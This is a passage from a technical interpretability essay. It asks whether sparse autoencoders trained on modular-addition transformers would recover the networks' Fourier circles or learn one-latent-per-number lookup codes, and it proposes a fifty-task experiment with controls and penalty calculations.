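These results describe the solution with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. Real circles also differ in radius, and the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network contained a sixth frequency that later layers barely used. But the gap between 6.37A and 2.24A is large enough that small departures from the idealised case shouldn't reverse the result.

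The result doesn't depend on circles either. The embedding layer produces only 113 different vectors for the 113 numbers (ignoring their position in the input), so a dictionary with 113 latents could memorise them even if their directions were random. If an autoencoder trained here found one latent per number, we would learn almost nothing about how the network represents numbers.

### What changes when the vector holds two numbers?

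Layers that combine the two numbers are a harder test. If attention simply adds the two embeddings at the equals sign, roughly as in the pizza algorithm, a lookup code with one latent per number would have two active latents and a penalty of 4.47A. The Fourier coordinates would have a penalty of about 8.1A on average, so the penalty still favours the lookup code.

But if each of the encoder's latents measures the vector along its own number's direction, the second number interferes. The reading for a number that is present can be as low as 0.55A, while the reading for an absent number can be as high as 2.32A, so no single threshold separates them. A latent for every unordered pair would require a dictionary of 6,441 latents, and it isn't obvious that an ordinary encoder could separate all of those either. The Fourier coordinates avoid this problem because an encoder can measure each of them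 in one linear step, whatever the two numbers are.

The lookup code becomes easy again after the MLP computes the sum. In a clock network, the sines and cosines of a + b lie on circles as the input numbers did, so the same comparison applies, with one latent per answer instead of one per input. But the MLP activations also contain other terms, so an autoencoder trained on all of them might need more latents.

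An autoencoder may be less likely to divide the pizza's midpoints into narrow ranges of angles, because their distance from the centre varies with a − b, from zero to the full radius. A latent for a narrow range of angles needs a threshold, and a threshold that suits long vectors will miss short ones. This may be why Michaud and colleagues found that autoencoders stopped dividing a circle when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. If that result carries over, an autoencoder trained on the midpoints might stay closer to the network's own coordinates than one trained on the embeddings.

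What an autoencoder would find among the pizza's MLP neurons is less clear, and one forum commenter doubted that it could capture their structure even in theory. The neurons approximate an integral:

∫ |cos(s/2 + φ)| cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) cos s, with φ running from −π to π

Here s is the angle of the sum, wₖ(a + b). Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. Its ReLU gives the height at one value of φ, and its output weight includes the factor cos(2φ) and the width. The neurons for one frequency differ mainly in φ, so s and one overall strength almost completely determine their activations.

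Each neuron in this scheme serves as one of many evenly spaced samples, so a list of directions with separate meanings isn't a natural way to describe what the neurons do. An autoencoder could reconstruct the activations with latents for ranges of s, and each latent might look interpretable, but the list of latents wouldn't show that the network is computing an integral.

### What have researchers tried?

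No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one of these networks and compares its latents with the known sines and cosines, though two studies come close.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't assume sparse activation. It finds at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. It starts from the principal components of the activations, discards those that barely vary, and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then rotates them to line up with the directions that most affect the next layer, and discards any that have no effect.

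The team applied the new method to five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, hoping for at most two features per frequency, each containing only that frequency. They examined the ten most important features in each of three layers of each network. A single wave explained more than 90% of the variation in 74 of these 150 features, compared with 68 of 150 for principal component analysis, and the whole difference came from one network. The new method was better at leaving out directions that later layers don't use. In the middle layer, its features included only three such directions across the five networks, while the principal components included about 14.

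So both methods found many of the network's waves without any sparsity penalty, but neither separated them all. The case of equal circles, where all ten directions have the same variance, suggests one reason. Principal component analysis can then find the ten-dimensional space but can't tell the circles apart. Even within one circle, any two perpendicular directions work equally well as axes. A fair test of an autoencoder should therefore check whether each latent stays within the plane of one circle, not whether it matches a particular sine or cosine.

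Bushnaq and colleagues also tried the method on two small language models, where its features were no easier to interpret than principal components. The method can partly recover dense variables in a network as simple as the Fourier transformer, but it isn't a working alternative to sparse autoencoders.

The other study, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several layers at once from one set of latents. It measured how much of each MLP neuron's input came from a single latent. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the largest contributor supplied about 30% of the input on average. An extra penalty could raise this share to 92% while increasing the reconstruction loss by only 25%.

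On a modular addition transformer, the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the share passed 60%. The study attributes this to each neuron needing both a sine and a cosine, which carry independent information, so no single latent can replace both. That fits what Nanda and colleagues found in the neurons, and it suggests that this network depends more on combinations of variables than the story model does.

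This result is weaker evidence about what the crosscoder learned. The study reports the loss and the share for this network, but not what the individual latents represented. A lookup code with one latent for each input number could face the same obstacle, because a neuron that helps add a and b needs information about both. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to plot each latent's activation against a and b. A Fourier latent would show waves, while a lookup latent would be active along a single row or column.

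### Why could a lookup code miss the algorithm?

Like the topic latents in the invented example, a lookup code for the embeddings would reconstruct every vector, be easy to label and pass an ablation test. Removing the latent for 50, for instance, would spoil only the sums that include 50.

A description in terms of number latents leaves out how the network gets from 50 and 80 to 17. We could record the answer to every sum, but that table would have 12,769 entries. The Fourier description replaces the table with five frequencies and two identities. It also explains facts that the table can't, such as why removing one frequency weakens every answer a little, or why a pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

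As with Bushnaq's unicorn, the two descriptions differ on inputs that never occur. We could set the ten coordinates of the first number to the position of 50.5 on every circle, and those of the second to 80.5. The Fourier description predicts that the network will answer 18, but a list of 113 numbers gives no prediction because neither input is on it. The network might not follow the formula so far from its training data, but an experiment like this could show which description is closer to how it works.

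The lookup dictionary still contains the circles, in the arrangement of its decoder directions. If we put the 113 latents in numerical order and looked for waves along that order, we would find the five frequencies. Bhalla and colleagues make the same point about the latents for days and years in language models. But here we know in advance that the latents form one group and that the right order is numerical. For an unfamiliar topic in a language model, we would have to discover both the group and its order.

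## What would a sparse-task experiment on a Fourier transformer test?

nostalgebraist's reply to Bushnaq is about networks with many rare tasks, so a transformer that only does modular addition can't test it. But we could train one small transformer on T separate modular additions, with only one in each input. If each task had its own sines and cosines, they would be active on nearly every input that contained the task and on no others. With fifty equally common tasks, each sine or cosine would have a density of about 2%.

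An autoencoder trained on this network might learn the sines and cosines, as nostalgebraist hoped, or it might learn a lookup code with a latent for each number. We could tell which, because we would know how the network adds. No one seems to have published this experiment.

### The closest existing experiments

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers of width 128 to compute x + y and x × y modulo 97, with x² + y² as a third task in some networks. Each network had to give every answer for each pair of numbers, so every task was present on every input. The runs show that a small transformer can learn several modular tasks at once. With the strongest weight decay (which shrinks the weights throughout training), networks with two tasks reached 90% accuracy on new pairs after about 13,000 steps and networks with three tasks took up to 30,500, while networks trained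 without weight decay never generalised.

Each operation had its own output layer, and Xu found these layers nearly at right angles to each other. This is weak evidence that the tasks used separate directions, because two random matrices of that size would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, as large as any similarity between output layers in the three-task networks. Two output layers can also use the same circles in different ways.

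Other researchers have used one task per input. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) gave a kernel method (not a neural network) an extra input bit that indicated which of two operations modulo 61 to perform. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) used many subtasks, each with its own control bit, and switched on exactly one of these bits per input. Each subtask was to determine whether a certain subset of the other bits contained an odd number of ones, so there were no circles to find.

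None of this work seems to include a sparse autoencoder. The crosscoders in *Interactions between crosscoder features* come closest, but their modular addition network had only one task.

### Keeping the tasks apart

If all fifty tasks used the same numbers and the same modulus, they would be one task, and the network would need only one set of circles. Networks do reuse addition circuits. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (*Assign and Add*, 2026) trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 59, with some of them given as variables, as in "b = 17, b + 19". The same MLP did the addition whether a number appeared directly or as a variable. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani (*Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*) found that networks trained on addition and subtraction used the same frequencies for both.

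The experimenter could give each task a different modulus or its own vocabulary, so that "50" in one task and "50" in another are unrelated tokens. If tasks with different moduli share number tokens, the embedding of "50" is the same in every task, so it would need a position on all the tasks' circles at once. With fifty tasks, that is 500 coordinates, nearly all of them active on every input. They could become sparse only after a later layer used the task flag to remove the other tasks' coordinates.

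Separate vocabularies avoid this, but they don't guarantee separate circles. The trigonometric identities work for any two angles, so the network could place all fifty vocabularies on the same five circles and add a marker for the task. Different moduli wouldn't prevent this, because the modulus only determines how far apart the numbers lie on a circle. The hand-built network in *Ping pong computation in superposition* uses a similar marker. When exactly one circuit runs on each input, a code for that circuit can switch off everything else, and the network makes no errors. Weight decay might also favour shared circles, since one addition circuit needs fewer weights than fifty.

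Separate vocabularies therefore seem the better choice, but the experimenter has to check whether the tasks still share circles. One measure is the fraction of one task's circles that lies within the ten dimensions of another task's circles. This is 100% if the tasks share circles and about 8% if their directions are random in 128 dimensions.

If the tasks share circles, the experimenter could put problems from two tasks in a small fraction of inputs and ask for both answers. Two numbers on the same circle would then get mixed up, unless attention kept them apart. As a last resort, the experimenter could place each task's embeddings on separate circles by hand and train only the later layers. But then they would have chosen the variables, so the test would lose much of its advantage over planted data.

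### How wide should the network be?

Each circle takes up two dimensions. Rangamani found the same ratio in repeated runs of a recurrent network, where the rank of the embedding was always twice the number of frequencies. If each task has five circles of its own, and all of them are at right angles, T tasks need 10T dimensions, so fifty tasks would need 500. At a width of 128, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, separate circles for fifty tasks would have to overlap in superposition.

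The MLP shouldn't also be a bottleneck, because computing in superposition is harder than storing information that way. In *Rotations in superposition*, 557 small circuits shared 1,000 neurons. With one circuit active at a time, all of them still worked after two rotations, but errors grew quickly in later layers. A one-layer transformer has only one MLP, so errors have less chance to build up. But at the limit that worked reliably in that study, each of fifty tasks sharing 512 neurons would have to use fewer than five, while a single-task network uses over 400.

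Theory is little help in choosing the number of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a one-layer network that can compute whether any two of d features are both active. The number of neurons it uses grows with the eighth power of log d. For 500 features, that factor alone is about two million. According to the survey, such results need a separate finite-width analysis before they provide practical estimates.

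The simplest solution is to keep the activation vectors at 128 dimensions and make the MLP wide. Even 433 neurons for each of the fifty tasks would add only about 5.5 million weights. Far fewer neurons may be enough, since Xu's networks learned three operations with 256 neurons in each of two layers.

A network without enough capacity for all its tasks may also drop some of them instead of using superposition. In one forum experiment, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions. When training minimised the usual squared error, the network learned only half of them. It learned all 100 only when the loss penalised large errors more heavily.

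### Checking the algorithm before training an autoencoder

The experimenter has to confirm that the network uses sines and cosines before comparing them with an autoencoder's latents. High accuracy doesn't show this, because networks can learn to add in other ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained on ordinary addition, with each number as a single token, could use several strategies, and the representation they learned varied with the optimizer. The models learned circular representations when a number took several tokens, because each token of the answer was then a sum modulo 1,000.

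The checks would be:

1. Test every task on pairs of numbers that the network has not seen. Training should include about 30% of each task's pairs, since Exoo and colleagues' network generalised only when it had seen at least a quarter.
2. Find each task's main frequencies and check that its numbers lie on a circle at each one.
3. Remove one task's frequencies from the activations. That task should fail while the others continue to work.
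4. Test whether the logits depend on a − b, which distinguishes a pizza from a clock.
5. Measure how much the tasks' circles overlap.

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* shows why the second check has to be done separately for each frequency. In its single-task network, the plane of the two largest principal components held only 30% of the variance and showed no circle. But in the plane of each main frequency, 97.6% to 99.6% of the signal oscillated at that frequency.

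The network had four main frequencies. An earlier run with the same settings, data and random seed had five, because small rounding differences on the GPU grew over 40,000 steps. The experimenter can't assume five frequencies per task, so the calculation for fifty tasks is only an estimate.

### Fifty tasks and 2,000 latents

Suppose each of the fifty tasks has modulus 113 and five frequencies, and all the circles have radius A. We train an autoencoder with 2,000 latents on the embeddings of the number tokens.

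The Fourier description needs 20 latents per task, or 1,000 in total, which leaves 1,000 unused. A lookup code needs 113 per task, or 5,650 in total, which is too many to fit. But switching one task from Fourier latents to a lookup code takes only 93 more, so the autoencoder could switch ten tasks and keep the other forty as Fourier tasks, using 1,930 latents in total.

It could also use the spare latents to divide the circles more finely. The Fourier description has four directions for each circle, one for each sign of the cosine and of the sine. With eight directions per circle, each task needs 40 latents, and fifty tasks need exactly 2,000. The table gives the average L1 penalty for these options, assuming exact reconstruction.

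| Description | Latents | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates for all 50 tasks | 1,000 | 6.37A |
| Lookup code for 10 tasks, Fourier coordinates for 40 | 1,930 | 5.54A |
| Eight directions around every circle | 2,000 | 5.27A |
| Lookup code for 6 tasks, six directions around every circle for 44 | 1,998 | 5.12A |
| Lookup code for all 50 tasks | 5,650 | 2.24A |

A limited dictionary reduces the benefit of a lookup code. With 2,000 latents, the best of these options lowers the penalty by only a fifth, while a full lookup code would lower it by about two thirds. But the Fourier description still isn't the best solution, because the autoencoder can use spare latents to divide the circles into arcs.

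An ordinary encoder can only approximate the activations that six or eight directions require, and the error could cancel part of the gain. But Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders did divide a circle, unless its radius varied widely. In 575-lab's network, each circle's radius varied by only 5% to 8%, so its circles are much closer to the ones that autoencoders keep dividing.

The result also depends on the type of autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder with k = 10 gains nothing from a lookup code, because the Fourier description already reconstructs every embedding exactly. With BatchTopK, the average L0 is 10 for the Fourier description and 8.2 for the mixture with ten lookup tasks. Setting the average to 8 would therefore encourage lookup codes, even though each task has ten coordinates.

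### Why density isn't enough

A signed Fourier latent is active on half of its task's numbers, and the task appears in 2% of inputs, so the latent has a density of about 1%. A lookup latent has a density of about 0.02%. Both would be sparse by the 10% cutoff that researchers used for Gemma.

Within a task, the two latents are easy to tell apart, because the Fourier latent is active on half of the numbers and the lookup latent on only 0.9%. The experimenter can easily measure this because they know which task each input contains. In a language model, we would first have to work out what the tasks are.

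A Fourier transform gives a more precise test. Bushnaq and colleagues used one to label their features from the activations on all 113² possible inputs. For the embeddings, we can take each latent's activations on the task's 113 numbers and calculate what share of their variation comes from the strongest frequency. For a signed Fourier latent, the share is about 84%, because cutting off the negative half of a wave adds some higher frequencies. For a latent that represents one of six directions around a circle, it is about 58%, and for one of eight, about 43%. For a latent that responds to a single number, it is about 2%, because a spike contains all 56 frequencies equally. The share doesn't depend on which direction a latent points in the plane of its circle.

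### Superposition makes small coordinates hard to read

Overlap between tasks could push an autoencoder towards lookup codes for a reason unrelated to the sparsity penalty. The embedding of one number has a length of 2.24A, and its projection onto a random direction in 128 dimensions is typically about 0.2A. This interference affects all 980 latents that the Fourier description has for the 49 absent tasks. To keep all but about one of them inactive, the encoder needs a threshold of about 0.6A. But a sine or cosine is smaller than 0.6 in magnitude for about 41% of numbers, so the same threshold would also turn off many of the present task's latents.

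Lookup latents have a much wider margin. With the frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network, a lookup latent has a value of 2.24A for its own number, at most 1.16A for other numbers in the task, and about 0.2A for numbers in other tasks, so one threshold can separate its own number from all the others.

The Fourier description can avoid this problem if each task has a marker that all its embeddings share. The encoder could then subtract a large amount from each latent unless its task's marker was present. The network might learn such a marker to help select among the tasks' answers, but it might not need one if the circles already identify the task.

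The experimenter should therefore also use sparse coding, which has no encoder to train. If sparse coding learned Fourier directions and the autoencoder didn't, the encoder would be the likely cause. If both learned lookup codes, the sparsity penalty would be a better explanation.

### What would each outcome mean?

| Outcome | What the experimenter would see | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier directions recovered | Opposed pairs of latents, each active on about half of one task's numbers | A limited dictionary can preserve codes that are dense within a rare task |
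| Lookup codes | Latents that respond to one number, with many tasks poorly reconstructed | Competition between tasks doesn't protect dense codes, even in a favourable case |
| Mixtures or partial arcs | Lookup codes for some tasks, or latents that cover part of a circle | The protection is partial and depends on the size of the dictionary |
| Shared circles | The tasks' circles lie in the same planes, and their coordinates are active on nearly every input | The network has one general addition circuit, so this doesn't test the reply |
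| Tasks not learned | Low accuracy on new pairs in some or all tasks | The result tells us about training the network, not about autoencoders |

Recovering the Fourier directions would be the best result for nostalgebraist, because it would show that an autoencoder can learn variables that are dense within a task even when a sparser description exists. Researchers could then look for similar groups of latents in language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* looked for opposed pairs among latents of all densities and found them mainly among the dense ones. In the fifty-task network, each task would have ten such pairs. They would rarely be active across all inputs, but nearly every number in the task would activate one latent from each pair.

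A pure lookup code would be surprising at this dictionary size, because 2,000 latents can cover only 17 tasks completely. Training would have left large errors on the other 33. This result would also be strong evidence that we can't rely on dictionary size to prevent lookup codes.

If the penalty determines the outcome, the most likely result seems to be latents that each cover part of a circle. A latent for a sixth of a circle would be harder to interpret than one for a single number or a coordinate. At a prime modulus, the numbers on an arc are usually not consecutive. With frequency 14, for example, neighbouring points on the circle are eight apart, so a latent might respond to numbers such as 2, 10, 18 and 26, and someone who didn't know about the circle would probably label it uninterpretable.

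Shared circles would still be interesting, because they would mean the network had turned many rare tasks into one common task. Llama 3.1 8B seems to do something similar when it adds months and hours as ordinary numbers. If networks did this reliably, it would weaken the assumption that rare tasks have their own rare variables.

### Varying the number of tasks and latents

A single result at T = 50 couldn't show whether the dictionary size caused it, so the experimenter should vary both T and the dictionary size. The next table shows what an autoencoder with 2,000 latents has room for.

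| Tasks | Dimensions for separate circles | Fourier latents | Lookup latents | What fits in 2,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 113 | Either |
| 12 | 120 | 240 | 1,356 | Either |
| 17 | 170 | 340 | 1,921 | Either |
| 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,650 | Fourier only |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 11,300 | Fourier only, with none to spare |
| 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 22,600 | Neither |

Up to 12 tasks fit in 128 dimensions without superposition. Comparing 12 tasks with 17 would help show the effect of superposition, since a complete lookup code fits in the dictionary in both cases. If the limit on dictionary size works as nostalgebraist hoped, latents should become more wave-like as the number of tasks rises from 17 to 100.

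The other test varies the dictionary size from 500 to 10,000 latents on the same fifty-task network, which makes it cleaner because the network's variables stay the same. The score for the strongest frequency should be highest near 1,000 latents and fall as the dictionary approaches 5,650. If the score stays high at 10,000, autoencoders are less prone to lookup codes than we'd expect from the penalties. If it is already low at 1,000, having too few latents doesn't do much to prevent lookup codes.

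Training the network would probably take longer than training the autoencoders. 575-lab's single-task run took about 21 minutes on an L4, a fairly modest GPU. Fifty tasks have fifty times as many training pairs, so the same number of passes through the data would take about 18 hours, or longer with a wider MLP. The experimenter would also need several runs, because the network can learn different frequencies even with identical settings.

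### Controls

An untrained network with the same architecture would show how much the autoencoder learns from the tokens alone. The network's number embeddings are random, so the latents shouldn't form waves along the numbers of a task. The autoencoder can still produce single-number latents, because the embedding layer has only 5,650 different number vectors. If the trained and untrained networks gave similar latents, the dictionary would reflect the list of inputs rather than anything the network had learned.

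Training an autoencoder on matched synthetic vectors would show whether the circles alone explain the result. To make these vectors, the experimenter would measure the plane and radius of each circle in the trained network, then generate points on those circles and leave out everything else. In 575-lab's network, the main circles accounted for 92% of the embeddings' variance, and other structure accounted for the rest. If an autoencoder learned Fourier directions from the synthetic vectors but not from the real embeddings, we would suspect that this other structure caused the difference.

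A variation of this experiment could keep the same planes but draw the ten coordinates of each task independently. The position on one circle would no longer determine the positions on the others, so 113 latents couldn't cover all the combinations. This is closer to Bushnaq's animal-drawing network, where size and furriness vary freely. If the autoencoder recovered these coordinates but not those of the actual numbers in modular addition, the small number of possible values would explain the lookup codes. We would then have less reason to expect lookup codes for tasks with many freely varying parts.

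### How is this different from planting features?

With planted vectors, the experimenter chooses the directions, densities and strengths, so the right answer is known and each property is easy to change separately. But there are no later layers, so calling one description correct can be arbitrary, as it was in the study of colours and shapes.

In the sparse-task network, the experimenter chooses the tasks and the network learns its features during training. Later layers use those features, which gives us a reason to prefer one description over another. The experimenter can replace the embeddings with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure the accuracy on each task. They can also move a number halfway between two positions on its circles and test whether the answer shifts to match, which can't be tested with planted vectors.

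A Fourier transformer gives experimenters less control and less certainty than planted data. They can't set the radius of a circle or the number of frequencies, and they have to learn the true features by reverse engineering, which could be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues' single-task network is unusually well understood, but nobody knows whether a network with fifty tasks would be as easy to interpret. Dalal and colleagues found that operations from different groups, such as addition and multiplication, had frequencies entangled in the same embedding dimensions, which made targeted interventions harder. Tasks that overlap in 128 dimensions could cause the same problem. An extra penalty during training separated the frequencies in that study, but it would also make the network's arrangement of features less like the one that ordinary training produces.

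The two kinds of test therefore work best together. Planted vectors can show how an autoencoder responds to density, and the trained network can show whether it responds the same way to variables that a network uses. The matched synthetic vectors connect the two tests because they have the same circles as the trained network, but no network produced them.

### Limits of the experiment

Each input in the experiment contains one task, identifiable from its vocabulary, and no two tasks need the same information. Ordinary text has no such boundaries, and a language model probably uses some variables for every task. The network also has no hierarchy apart from any task markers, so the experiment would tell us little about feature absorption.

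Equal task frequencies are another simplification, and they probably make lookup codes less attractive. If the second most common task were half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, the ten most common tasks would make up 65% of inputs. If those ten used a lookup code and the other forty used Fourier latents, the total would still be 1,930 latents, but the average penalty would fall from 5.54A to 3.68A. The experimenter could test this with uneven frequencies, as *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* did for its subtasks.

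Modular addition also has unusually few possible values. A task with fifty freely varying quantities would have far too many combinations for an autoencoder to give each one its own latent, though it could still do so for the common ones. So if the autoencoder learns a lookup code here, the experiment might exaggerate the problem in a language model. It might understate the problem if the autoencoder finds a Fourier code when the tasks are equally common.

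The experimenter also chooses how many tasks there are and how often each occurs. So even recovering all fifty sets of circles perfectly would give no evidence about how many separate tasks a language model has, or whether it does only one at a time.
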